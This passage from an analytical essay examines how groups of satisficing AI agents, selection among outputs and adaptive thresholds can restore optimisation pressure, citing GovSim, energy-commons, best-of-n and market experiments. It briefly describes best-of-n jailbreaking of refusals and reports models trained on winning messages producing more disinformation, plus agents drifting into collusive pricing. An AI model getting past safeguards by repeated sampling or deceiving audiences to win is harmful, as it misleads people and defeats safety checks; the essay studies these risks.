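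An unsatisfied agent's behaviour depends on its design. The threshold rule doesn't select an action, since no policy is acceptable. A sequential satisficer keeps searching. A capped maximiser scores min(U, 4), which equals U when the catch is below 4 tonnes, so below that target it behaves exactly like a plain maximiser of the catch. It has an incentive to stay out longer, use finer nets and enter protected waters. Only an agent that gives up, or one that lowers its aspiration level as Simon's does, reduces pressure on the stock.

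The same thing can happen to the retailer's purchasing agents. When one ordinary deal in 1,000 was acceptable, a sequential satisficer made no deal more than 1,000 times as likely as before. If other agents have already taken 99 out of every 100 of those deals, only one deal in 100,000 is still acceptable. The factor then rises to 100,000, which raises the optimisation pressure from about 10 bits to nearly 17. If the disastrous deals, which are one in ten million, are still on offer, the agent's chance of making one rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100.

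Nobody has changed this agent or its threshold. But the guarantee for a single sequential satisficer depended on good-enough options staying as common as they were, and other satisficers can use them up. The ordinary deals probably go first, because careful human buyers also want them. The remaining deals will then tend to be ones where the supplier saves money by using thinner material or skipping tests.

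### Copies acting at once

The hundred purchasing agents are likely to be copies of one model with the same instructions. This doesn't change their average behaviour, but it can make their combined total much larger on a bad day.

Suppose a hundred agents each place one order a week, and each has a one-in-ten chance of choosing a small supplier that can fill twenty orders a week. On average the supplier gets ten orders. If the agents choose independently, the chance of more than twenty orders is less than 1 in 1,000. If they all reason identically from the same information, either none of them chooses the supplier or all hundred do, so the chance of overload is 1 in 10. A shared threshold has a similar effect. As a resource runs short, agents with varied targets become dissatisfied a few at a time, while identical agents facing the same conditions all become dissatisfied at once.

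Copies also have an advantage, because an agent that knows the others will reason as it does can consider what would happen if they all took the same amount, and choose accordingly. In principle, this solves the problem in Manheim's second model without any agent seeing the others' variables, if each knows N and T. Language models don't seem to do this reliably without help.

### Language models in a shared fishery

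The best-known experiment is GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built to test whether language models can manage a shared resource. In one of its three scenarios, five agents fish a lake that holds at most 100 tonnes. Each month they choose their catches privately and simultaneously, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity, so the group can take 50 tonnes a month indefinitely, or 10 tonnes each. If the stock falls below 5 tonnes, it never recovers. The grazing and pollution scenarios use the same mathematics. Each run has five instances of the same model, as *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) also describes.

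GPT-4o, the best of the models, kept the resource going for the full twelve months in 53.3 per cent of runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 46.7 per cent, and most of the others never did. These models are long out of date, and they were not satisficers, since each fisherman was prompted to optimise his long-run income. The collapses therefore show that the models were poor at long-run maximising, but they are not direct evidence about thresholds.

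When the researchers removed the discussion, agents overused the resource by about 22 per cent more. In most discussions, agents had settled on a cap at or below the sustainable amount, which amounts to choosing a t that keeps N × t within the shared limit. Another variation added a sentence to each agent's memory stating how much everyone could take before the stock would start to shrink, and this lengthened survival by four months on average. The agents apparently failed in part because they could not work out the safe amount for themselves.

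Piatti and colleagues also gave a group of four GPT-4o agents three months to settle into a sustainable pattern, then added a fifth that cared only about its own profit. The survival rate fell to 33.3 per cent. Because the newcomer was both an extra agent and a greedy one, the result doesn't show how much harm a moderate fifth agent would have done.

### Four households and one reserve

A more recent experiment comes close to testing the N × t arithmetic directly. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of one model run four households that share an energy reserve. Each household needs 10 kWh a night and has 7.25 kWh left over from the day, so it is 2.75 kWh short. Together, the households need another 4 × 2.75 = 11 kWh per round.

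The researchers kept that need fixed and varied how fast the reserve could refill. Like a fish stock, the reserve renews fastest when half full, and it starts at that level. They ran each condition ten times with each of three models, for 24 rounds a run, and measured the reserve's average shortfall from the half-full level. A shortfall of 0 means the reserve never ended a round below that level, and 1 would mean it was empty throughout.

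| Fastest renewal (kWh per round) | Joint need (kWh per round) | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 | 11 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 11.00 | 11 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| 10.00 | 11 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 9.17 | 11 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

The reserve held as long as the households' combined need did not exceed its maximum renewal rate, and drained when the need was higher. In the last condition, the reserve was practically empty at some point in 29 of the 30 runs. The households then had to buy expensive power from the grid, and they made 93 to 99 per cent of those purchases in the second half of the run.

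The agents did not have to be greedy for this to happen. In the last condition, total requests over the first twelve rounds averaged about 9.5 kWh for GPT, 10.2 kWh for Grok and 13.6 kWh for Gemini, or 1.04, 1.11 and 1.48 times the fastest renewal. The GPT and Grok households therefore drained the reserve while asking for a little less than their joint need. Small cuts would have avoided the collapse. The shortfall was 1.83 kWh per round, less than half a kilowatt-hour per household, and each household could switch off up to 3 kWh of flexible demand. The prompt also included a warning that drawing heavily on the reserve would lower its future capacity for everyone.

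These agents were not designed as satisficers either, although they come closer than the GovSim fishermen. The software capped each request at what the household still needed, so no agent could gain by taking more. Within that cap, the prompt told each agent to protect its own supply and to limit both grid purchases and switching off. Each agent resembles a maximiser capped at its own need, and four of them were enough to empty the reserve.

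Self-interest alone does not explain the result. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated how self-interested households would behave if they gave future rounds more or less weight. With a discount factor of 0.95 per round, the households would preserve the reserve in all four conditions. At 0.90, they would drain it in the last two, about as badly as the models did. Giving the models more time to reason helped only Gemini, whose shortfall in the last condition fell from 0.455 to 0.102.

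The experiment leaves two of the earlier questions open. We can't tell whether unsatisfied agents would have searched harder, because the grid automatically covered any need that the reserve could not, so they had nowhere else to search. We also can't compare these groups with a mixed one, because every group consisted of copies of a single model.

### Agents told to be moderate

The bound of N × t also assumes that each agent stops at t. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested this in *BioBlue* with two older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in runs of 100 steps with one agent each. Some of the tasks were about homeostasis, which means keeping a quantity near a target. The agent's reward fell if the quantity went too high or too low.

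With one target, both models mostly succeeded. With two independent targets, they often began well, then drifted into maximising one quantity and neglecting the other. In one run, GPT-4o mini started adding 5 units more at nearly every step and finished almost 11,000 units above its target. Models that drifted usually did not recover, even though they were shown their falling rewards. The researchers had told these agents to be moderate and rewarded them for it, but nothing in how the agents chose enforced a threshold. Newer models may well do better, but a fleet owner who relies on instructions alone can only estimate t, because instructions don't enforce a limit on it.

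Agents trained from scratch had even more trouble. Pihlakas (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, used reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) to train agents in small grid worlds. When the task was to eat as much as possible, the best of them scored 19.88, about the same as a program with handwritten rules. When the task was to eat enough but not too much, and the map varied, the trained agents struggled to learn when to stop. They scored between −90.68 and −92.35, while the handwritten program scored 8.20 and an agent that moved at random scored −90.75.

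Only one of the grid worlds had two agents, who shared a single food tile that never ran out but could feed only one of them at a time. The handwritten agents took turns well and scored 41.50. GPT-4o-mini scored 11.35 in a single trial, and most of the trained agents did about as badly as random ones when the map varied. Pihlakas trained some pairs as two separate networks and others as two agents sharing one network, which allows a small test of how copies behave together. In five of six comparisons, both kinds of pair failed. In the sixth, on a fixed map, the separate networks scored −3.64 and the shared one −43.88. One comparison is weak evidence, but it fits the worry that identical agents get in each other's way.

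The handwritten program comes closest to a true satisficer in any of these experiments, since its rules are built around eating and keeping its food level within range. In a world with a single agent, where food grows back more slowly the less of it is left, the program scored 0.64 and the random agent scored 9.04. The program went straight to the food and started eating, whereas the food had already spread across the map by the time the random agent found any.

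## Selection and competition among satisficers

A group of satisficers can stay within every shared limit and still put strong optimisation pressure on its proxy if someone compares the results and keeps the best. No agent has to raise its threshold or search harder. The retailer selects this way when it signs only the best of its hundred deals, and customers do so when they pick the cheapest of many adequate products.

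### The best of a hundred moderate deals

Suppose each purchasing agent draws at random from the top tenth of ordinary deals, ranked by saving. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 does this by design. A sequential satisficer does it too, if a tenth of ordinary deals meet its threshold and it searches in random order. Either way, no deal becomes more than ten times as likely as it was among human buyers.

Now let N such agents draw independently, and let the retailer keep the deal with the largest saving. Give each deal a position u, which is the fraction of ordinary deals that save more than it does. The best deal of all has u = 0, and each agent's draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and q. The retailer keeps the smallest of the N positions. That position is larger than u only if all N draws are, which has probability (1 − u/q)<sup>N</sup>. Two results follow:

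expected position of the kept deal = q/(N + 1)

factor by which a deal at position u becomes more likely = (N/q)(1 − u/q)<sup>N−1</sup>

The probability of the very best deals rises most, to as much as N/q times what it was among human buyers. With q = 0.1 and N = 100, this maximum is 1,000 times, and the kept deal lies on average in about the top 0.1 per cent. A single agent with q = 0.001 has the same maximum.

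The hundred agents are not quite equivalent to that single agent. The single agent makes every deal in the top 0.1 per cent exactly 1,000 times as likely and never takes any other. With the hundred, the factor falls from 1,000 at the very top to about 370 at the 0.1 per cent mark and about 6 at the 0.5 per cent mark. But the quantilizer's safety guarantee uses the largest factor to bound the probability of a rare disaster, and that factor is the same for both.

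Measured in bits, the ceiling is log<sub>2</sub>(1/q) + log<sub>2</sub>N. Here the agents' own rule contributes 3.3 bits and the retailer's choice contributes 6.6.

This can affect the retailer. Suppose, for example, that the 0.1% of ordinary deals with the largest savings all come from suppliers who skip their safety tests.

| Agents | Average position of the signed deal | Largest factor | Chance that the supplier skipped its tests |
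|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | top 5% | 10 | 1% |
| 10 | top 0.9% | 100 | 9.6% |
| 100 | top 0.1% | 1,000 | 63% |
| 1,000 | top 0.01% | 10,000 | over 99.99% |

The agents are the same in every row. The harm rises because I put all the dangerous suppliers at the top of the ranking, where we would expect them under Goodhart's law. If late delivery is equally common at every level of saving, the retailer's choice doesn't change its probability. Selection among satisficers always restores pressure on the proxy, but it does damage only where the proxy diverges from the retailer's wider aim.

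The calculation also assumes independent draws. If a hundred copies all arrive at the same deal, the best of the hundred is no better than any one of them. Correlation therefore weakens selection, although it also makes the agents more likely to all overload one small supplier. It can't raise the ceiling, because the chance that at least one of N agents finds a given deal is never more than N times the chance that one agent does. Signing more deals also weakens selection. If the retailer signs the ten best deals instead of only the best one, the ceiling for an average signed deal falls from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 100.

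### Best-of-n sampling

Developers of language models use the same procedure, which they call best-of-n sampling. They draw n answers from a reference model, score each with a reward function, and return the highest-scoring one. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) examines how far this moves the answers from those of the reference model. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the factor by which each answer has become more likely, averaged over the answers that the procedure returns.

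Many earlier papers had stated that this divergence equals

log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. However many samples one draws, the better answer can at most double in probability, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when each answer is so improbable that n draws rarely repeat one, which is probably the usual situation for long texts.

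The bound on the divergence is 3.6 nats (5.2 bits) for n = 100 and 5.9 nats (8.5 bits) for n = 1,000. The divergence grows slowly with n, while the chance of beating a fresh answer from the reference model can reach n/(n + 1), or about 99 per cent for n = 100. Beirami and colleagues conclude that n below 1,000 can give very good trade-offs between this chance and the divergence. They want low divergence because it implies that the model has largely kept its abilities.

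That is less reassuring for rare disasters, because an average can stay small while a few improbable answers become far more likely. Going from 100 samples to 1,000 adds only 2.3 to the bound, but it raises the largest possible factor from 100 to 1,000. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives bounds for a whole family of measures, the Rényi divergences, which have an adjustable parameter α:

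(1/(α − 1)) × log(n<sup>α</sup>/(α(n − 1) + 1))

As α approaches 1, the measure becomes the KL divergence. As α grows, the largest factor gets more weight and the bound approaches log n. This corresponds to an n-fold increase, which is the extra factor of N in the retailer's case.

An attacker can use selection too. Beirami and colleagues mention that other researchers have used best-of-n effectively to jailbreak models, or get past their safeguards. If a model refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000, an attacker who tries 1,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one answer, which may be enough.

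### Random traders in an efficient market

The retailer selects deliberately, but the rules of a market can select without anyone intending it. In the best-known demonstration, *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) replaced human traders with programs that made random bids and offers. The only restriction was that the programs could not buy above their value or sell below their cost, which is about the lowest threshold a trader could sensibly have.

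*The Importance of Structural Rationality* (Sunder, 2022) describes how the experiment came about. Students in Sunder's course on program trading at Carnegie Mellon University had written trading programs and wanted to compete against one by their teacher. Gode and Sunder wrote one with a single line of strategy. As a seller, it asks a random price between its cost and $200, and as a buyer, it bids a random amount between zero and the item's value to it. Twelve copies, six buyers and six sellers, then traded in a continuous double auction, in which anyone can post a price at any time and a trade takes place when a bid meets an offer.

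Gode and Sunder measured success by allocative efficiency, the share of the largest possible total gain that the traders achieved together. The random programs reached about 99 per cent, almost the same as human traders. Gode and Sunder suspected a bug and spent months looking for one. They found several, but fixing them did not change the result.

Suppose one buyer values an item at $100 and another at $50, and each bids a random amount up to their own valuation. The first buyer outbids the second three times in four, although neither is trying to win. Because the auction takes the higher bid, it tends to give the item to the buyer who values it more.

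The same rule can favour suppliers who skip safety tests. Suppose careful suppliers have a cost of $60 and careless ones $40, each asks a random price between its cost and $200, and the order goes to the lowest price. A careless supplier gets the order 56 per cent of the time when there is one supplier of each kind, and 87 per cent of the time when there are ten of each. This happens even though no supplier is trying to undercut the others, because with more offers the lowest is more likely to come from a supplier with low costs. The outcome is a success by the standard of allocative efficiency, which includes only the traders' own costs and values.

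Later work has narrowed Gode and Sunder's conclusions, especially those about prices. Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that the random traders' average price can be far from the theoretical equilibrium when supply and demand are asymmetric, and that probability theory alone is enough to predict the gap. They proposed traders with a simple form of learning, which behaved much more like humans. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, denied that the original random traders' prices converge at all. In their comparison, the median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for random traders and 1.70 for people.

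Gjerstad and Shachat also object to the claim that the high efficiency comes from the market's rules and not from the traders. Gode and Sunder called their restriction a budget constraint and treated it as part of the market. But a real market has no information about what an item is worth to each buyer, so it cannot stop a buyer from paying more than that. The restriction has to be part of how the traders behave, and random traders without it did not reach efficient outcomes. This objection seems right to me, and it makes the result more relevant to satisficers, because the threshold then belongs to the agents and the market still produces a nearly maximal total from many low thresholds.

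The number of draws also matters. In Gode and Sunder's auction, each trade cancelled all outstanding bids and offers, so the remaining traders made new random ones. In *Allocative efficiency and traders' protection under zero intelligence behavior*, LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2008) ran a similar auction 500 times with 200 traders, with and without this rule. Average efficiency was 91.0 per cent with new draws and 49.7 per cent when each trader had only one chance to name a price. The worst run with new draws was more efficient than the best run without them. This fits the best-of-N calculation, in which more draws give the selector more to choose from. They also found that a market can perform well even if traders don't all draw again after every trade.

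The finding that nearly mindless traders can achieve high efficiency has therefore withstood the criticism, provided the traders refuse losses and get repeated chances to trade, but the claim about prices has not. For the purchasing agents, this means that a market can push business towards the cheapest suppliers even if every buyer and supplier is easily satisfied, though prices may be erratic along the way.

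### Whether competition weeds out satisficers

A market of random traders gives a cleverer trader a chance to do better. In *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, Wright and Wellman took markets in which simple traders of this kind had settled into an equilibrium, used reinforcement learning to look for better strategies, and found some. If these strategies earn more, one might expect them to replace the satisficers.

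Armen Alchian wrote in 1950 that the economic system selects firms by profit, so that firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear. Milton Friedman drew the stronger conclusion in 1953 that economists may treat firms as if they maximised expected returns, because firms that behave otherwise tend to lose resources. Alchian is often cited for this view but was more sceptical, since in his account a firm only has to do better than its rivals, which may be far from the best possible. Positive profit is also a threshold that a satisficer can meet.

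Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, reached nearly the opposite of Friedman's conclusion. In their model, an entrepreneur raises money from investors, earns an uncertain income, and decides how much to pay out and how much to keep in reserve. The firm fails if the reserve runs out. An entrepreneur who maximises the expected discounted value of payouts pays out everything above a certain reserve level, because beyond that level a dollar is worth more to investors than to the firm. Because the reserve is capped at that level, a run of losses eventually exhausts it. Firms that pay out less than they earn on average can let their reserves grow, and some survive forever.

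Suppose a firm pays a small regular dividend, after which its reserve rises by one unit in 60 per cent of months and falls by one unit in the rest. If the firm starts with five units and lets the reserve grow, it has a 13 per cent chance of ever running out. If it instead pays out every unit above five, it is certain to run out eventually, because five bad months in a row would empty the reserve at any time.

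Dutta and Radner conclude that after a long time practically none of the surviving firms will have maximised profits, as long as new firms are diverse enough and investors will fund some that pay less than the maximum. The survivors may be maximising something else, such as their own chance of survival, rather than satisficing, and they build up larger reserves than the profit maximisers do. An AI agent that competition had selected for holding on to resources would not obviously be safer than one that maximised savings.

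The result fails if others can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, because investors then have no reason to fund anything less profitable, and only profit maximisers get money. Dutta and Radner thought it self-evident that real firms can't be copied this way, and even a short delay in copying restores their result. AI agents come much closer to meeting this condition, since a developer can make a thousand copies of a successful agent in the time it takes to rent the computers. The agent's customers, contracts and private data are harder to copy, so the condition probably won't hold exactly for AI businesses either.

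How the selector chooses also matters. Suppose ninety of the retailer's agents are satisficers that save about 5 per cent, and ten are maximisers that save 20 per cent. If the retailer keeps every agent that saves at least 5 per cent, all hundred stay. If it instead drops the worse half each month and replaces it with copies of the better half, the number of maximisers goes from 10 to 20, 40, 80 and then 100. After four months no satisficers are left, although they all met their target every month.

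Selecting agents by their results adds optimisation pressure only if the agents differ in lasting ways. If all hundred are identical sequential satisficers, the better half in any month are those that happened to draw good deals, and copies of them will do no better next month. The retailer can still add pressure by choosing among their deals, but not by choosing among the agents. In practice, agents that start out identical may come to differ, for example because they hire different delegates. Ranking by results would then favour those that hired maximisers.

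### A few maximisers among many satisficers

Satisficers may also have to share a market with maximisers that nobody removes. How much a few maximisers matter depends on whether the agents' actions are strategic substitutes or strategic complements. Actions are substitutes if one agent doing more of something gives others a reason to do less. Fishing from a limited stock is often like this, since a large catch by one boat leaves less for the rest. Actions are complements if one agent doing more gives others a reason to do more too. Price cuts often work this way, because a shop may have to lower its prices when its rivals do.

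Haltiwanger and Waldman modelled populations in which some agents form accurate expectations and others do not, in *Rational Expectations and the Limits of Rationality* (1985) and a 1989 paper. *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes* (Fehr and Tyran, 2005) summarises the finding. When actions are strategic substitutes, rational agents act against the errors of the others, so a rational minority can bring the total close to what it would be if everyone were rational. When they are strategic complements, rational agents do better by partly copying the others, which magnifies the errors.

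These models divide agents by foresight, not by whether they have a threshold, but the reasoning carries over to any fixed group of satisficers. Suppose agents choose how large a saving to demand from suppliers. Eighty per cent are satisficers that always demand 5 per cent, and the rest are maximisers. If everyone were a maximiser, all would demand 20 per cent. A maximiser's best demand x depends on the average demand A:

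x = 20 + b(A − 20)

The number b is positive for complements and negative for substitutes. Since A = 0.2x + 0.8 × 5, we can solve for both.

| Type of interaction | b | Maximisers demand | Average demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | 0.8 | 8.6% | 5.7% |
| None | 0 | 20% | 8.0% |
| Substitutes | −0.8 | 28.3% | 9.7% |

When agents' actions are complements, the satisficers restrain the maximisers, and the group is more moderate than its mix of agents would suggest. When their actions are substitutes, the maximisers take what the satisficers leave and demand more than they would among only maximisers. Per-agent thresholds therefore limit optimisation pressure more in some markets than in others, even with the same agents.

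The fishery shows that, under substitutes, a few maximisers can be enough to make a growing stock shrink. Twenty satisficing boats caught 80 tonnes a year, and the stock grew. If two of them become maximisers that can each land 20 tonnes a year, the total catch rises to 18 × 4 + 2 × 20 = 112 tonnes, and the stock shrinks. The maximisers can catch more because the satisficing boats leave fish in the sea.

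Fehr and Tyran report experiments on the same contrast. Groups of four people set prices, and each person's pay-off depended on their own price and the average of the other three. Partway through, the money supply fell, and everyone knew that it had, so the old prices were no longer right. The game had two versions, which differed in whether a higher average price among the others made it better to raise one's own price or to lower it. Real pay-offs at each person's best price were the same in both versions.

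In theory, if all four players are backward-looking and expect last period's average to continue, prices need 12 periods to reach the new equilibrium under both complements and substitutes. If one player instead foresees what the other three will do, prices need 11 periods under complements but only 2 under substitutes. The actual groups differed in the predicted direction. Under substitutes, roughly 70 per cent of people moved to the new equilibrium price at once. Fehr and Tyran's later *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction* (2008) likewise describes adjustment as extremely quick under substitutes and very slow under complements.

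The high share of immediate movers suggests that the setting also changed how people reasoned. Fehr and Tyran attribute this to the higher cost of mistakes under substitutes, where the best action lies far from what the naive players do. A purchasing agent that learns from its results might likewise gain more from abandoning its threshold in a market of substitutes, although these experiments did not involve thresholds.

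In another of their games, prices could settle at either a good or a bad equilibrium. When the pay-off tables made the bad one look attractive, groups drifted towards it. Several players tried to pull their group back by setting very low prices, but they lost money for several periods and gave up. Under complements, then, a moderate majority holds back a greedy minority, but a few well-informed agents may also be unable to rescue a majority that is doing the wrong thing.

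A maximiser's effect on the group also depends on its capacity. The two maximising boats can undo the restraint of the other eighteen only because each can land five times as much as a satisficer wants. Fehr and Tyran make a similar point about an experimental asset market in which every trader had enough cash to buy all the assets on sale. A few accurate traders could therefore bid up a price that was too low, but to bring down a price that was too high, they would have needed to sell assets they did not own. A cap on how much any one agent can buy would weaken a maximiser in the same way, whatever its objective.

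### Language models trained on what wins

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens to language models when an audience selects among their outputs. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for election candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and twenty customers, voters or readers, all simulated by GPT-4o-mini, said which they preferred.

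El and Zou trained the models on the winners in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the version most of the audience preferred, together with the reasoning that led to it. In text feedback, the model also learns to predict what each member of the audience thought of the two versions. GPT-4o then checked the models' messages about new items for harmful content, and the table gives the percentage it flagged.

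| Harmful content | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Populism in elections | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
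| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Harmful content increased in nine of the ten rows, even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful. The exception is Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell under both methods. One false sales claim was that a watch case was made of soft silicone, when the product description did not mention silicone.

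Training made the messages more competitive in most cases. After either kind of training, Llama's sales pitches won about 56 per cent of comparisons against the untrained model, where 50 per cent would be even. Human readers also preferred the pitches from the text-feedback version, in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent). Qwen's sales pitches improved by only 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points, yet misrepresentation still rose, which makes it harder to say that the false claims won customers over. The paper's abstract pairs some gains with harms that came from different models or training methods, so the separate results are a better guide.

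Many of the harms are also rare. Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose from about 9 pitches in 1,024 before training to about 15 after rejection fine-tuning, and its social media disinformation rose from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 41. Choosing the better of two messages can at most double the frequency of any kind of message, for the same reason that choosing among N agents multiplies it by at most N. Even a doubling would require the audience to prefer the false post almost every time. Disinformation more than doubled, so the fine-tuning itself probably strengthened the tendency beyond what the choice between two posts would have done.

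These models were not satisficers, because El and Zou optimised them to win, and neither the models nor the training had a level at which a message counted as persuasive enough. But the untrained models that wrote the first pairs of messages were not trying to beat each other. The pressure came from keeping the audience's favourite message and training on it, and a threshold inside the model writing the messages would not have removed that step. A closer test would put the threshold in the selection step, by training on any message that, say, 40 per cent of the audience would accept, and check whether false claims still increase.

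## Thresholds that rise with what others achieve

So far, each purchasing agent has kept its 5 per cent threshold regardless of what it or the others achieved. People's standards usually change with experience. A buyer who gets used to saving 8 per cent stops thinking of 5 per cent as good, and a buyer whose colleagues all save 8 per cent may do the same. Economists and engineers have studied groups of agents whose thresholds change in this way. Under certain conditions, such a group reaches the outcome that a single maximiser controlling the whole group would have chosen, even though no member ever looks for the best option.

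### How an aspiration level moves

Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998), in *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation*, analysed a simple rule, which Napel (2002), in *Aspiration Adaptation in the Ultimatum Minigame*, also uses. An agent repeats its last action if the payoff reached its aspiration level. If the payoff fell short, the agent switches to another action with some probability, which grows with the shortfall but never reaches 1. The aspiration level then moves towards the latest payoff:

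new level = λ × old level + (1 − λ) × latest payoff

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the threshold moves. With λ = 1 the threshold is fixed, and with λ = 0 it equals the agent's last payoff. The agent needs to know only its own last action and payoff, not that other agents are involved.

Suppose two suppliers sell the same part, and each sets a high or a low price every month. Each earns 2 if both prices are high and 1 if both are low. If one undercuts the other, it earns 3 and the other earns nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma because a supplier always earns more by setting a low price, whatever its rival does, yet both earn more when both prices are high than when both are low. "Cooperation" here means keeping prices high at the buyers' expense.

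The table follows one possible run with λ = 0.8, in which both suppliers start with low prices and an aspiration level of 1.5.

| Month | Prices (A, B) | Payoffs (A, B) | Aspiration levels (A, B) | Dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low, low | 1, 1 | 1.50, 1.50 | both |
| 2 | high, low | 0, 3 | 1.40, 1.40 | A |
| 3 | low, low | 1, 1 | 1.12, 1.72 | both |
| 4 | high, high | 2, 2 | 1.10, 1.58 | neither |
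| 5 | high, high | 2, 2 | 1.28, 1.66 | neither |

A tries a high price after the first month, loses its sales and goes back. B's good month has raised its aspiration level, so a payoff of 1 disappoints B more than before. After the third month both happen to switch. Both are satisfied from then on, so neither changes its price again, and their aspiration levels climb towards 2.

The suppliers can also get used to low prices. If they don't switch early on, their levels sink towards 1 and their dissatisfaction fades. Suppose each switches with a probability equal to its shortfall, up to 30 per cent. The chance that neither ever leaves low prices is then 16 per cent if λ = 0.5, but only 0.7 per cent if λ = 0.8. With the higher λ, the levels fall more slowly, so the suppliers stay dissatisfied for longer and have more chances to switch.

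Karandikar and colleagues also let the aspiration levels occasionally tremble, or jump at random. They proved that if the levels move slowly enough and trembles are rare enough, both players must eventually cooperate most of the time. A small upward tremble can move two suppliers away from low prices, because the dissatisfied supplier tries a high price, its rival briefly earns 3, and the rival then expects more than 1. A tremble can also move them away from high prices. But the supplier that loses its sales soon cuts its price, and both then earn 1 while still expecting nearly 2, so they keep trying other prices until both return to high ones.

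The starting point matters more without trembles. In *Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Interaction Games*, Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (2001) found two kinds of stable outcome in a related model. One is Pareto-efficient, meaning no player can gain unless another loses. The other is a "protected" Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing its own action alone, and neither loses if the other changes its action. Low prices from both suppliers are an outcome of the second kind, and suppliers that start with low expectations can stay there.

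Napel applied the rule to bargaining. One player offers either an equal split, worth 2 to each, or a split that gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1. The responder can reject the unequal split, which leaves both with nothing. In simulations with λ = 0.8 and about one tremble every 20 rounds, the players split the surplus equally in 62 per cent of rounds, split it unequally in 37 per cent, and wasted it in only 1.5 per cent. Players did better if they were slow to lower their aspirations and slow to change their action when badly disappointed, although two such players wasted more of the surplus when they met. An owner who wants an agent to bargain well therefore has a reason to make its threshold quick to rise and slow to fall.

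### Firms that aspire to the average profit

An aspiration level can also depend on other agents' results. Dixon (2000), in *Keeping up with the Joneses*, models an economy with many identical markets, each shared by two firms. A firm keeps its strategy if its profit reaches its aspiration level. Otherwise it tries another, and every strategy has at least a small chance of being chosen. In the long run, the aspiration level must be at least the average profit across the economy, because firms that earn less face pressure from shareholders and the risk of takeover. Market selection in this model changes firms' thresholds rather than determining which firms survive.

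Dixon proved that practically every market ends up colluding, meaning that its two firms maximise their joint profit. The theorem requires that two firms can reach the highest joint profit while earning equal amounts, and that some share of markets collude at some point. Colluding firms each earn at least the average, so they never change their behaviour, and the share of colluding markets can only grow. In any other market, the firms stop changing only if both earn at least the average. Firms cannot all earn more than the average, so the whole economy can settle only when they all earn the same amount. Because some markets already collude, that amount must be the collusive profit.

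In one of Dixon's simulations, two firms in each market have no costs and choose how much to produce, and the price is 1 minus their total output. In the Nash equilibrium, where neither firm can gain by changing its output alone, each produces a third and earns 0.111. Colluding firms each produce a quarter and earn 0.125, and buyers pay 0.50 instead of 0.33. At first, more markets settled at the Nash equilibrium than at collusion, because 0.111 was above the average profit. Once the average passed 0.111, firms in those markets became dissatisfied and tried other outputs at random. Average profit fell sharply for a while, then recovered and eventually reached 0.125. The firms didn't communicate or agree on anything, and the theorem holds even if a firm ignores its rival's existence.

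The result depends on whom the firms compare themselves with. If they aspire to the highest profit any firm has ever made, the two firms in a market can never both be satisfied, so the experimenting never stops. Dixon also cites a 1997 model by Fernando Vega-Redondo in which firms in a single market imitate their most successful competitors. That market becomes fully competitive, because the firm that produces more earns more than its rival even when the extra output lowers profits for both. The result also depends on whether partners stay together. In Vega-Redondo and Palomino (1999), *Convergence of aspirations and (partial) cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma*, players meet a new partner every round and aspire to a level based on the population's payoffs, and only some of them end up cooperating.

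When two firms have unequal costs, the higher-cost firm earns less than the average profit even if they collude, so it keeps experimenting and breaks up the collusion. In one example, Dixon restored collusion by letting the inefficient firm aspire to somewhat less than the average, but some economies then got stuck at low profits. Real industries have many unequal firms, so Dixon's description of cooperation in the model as "almost inevitable" is too strong for them.

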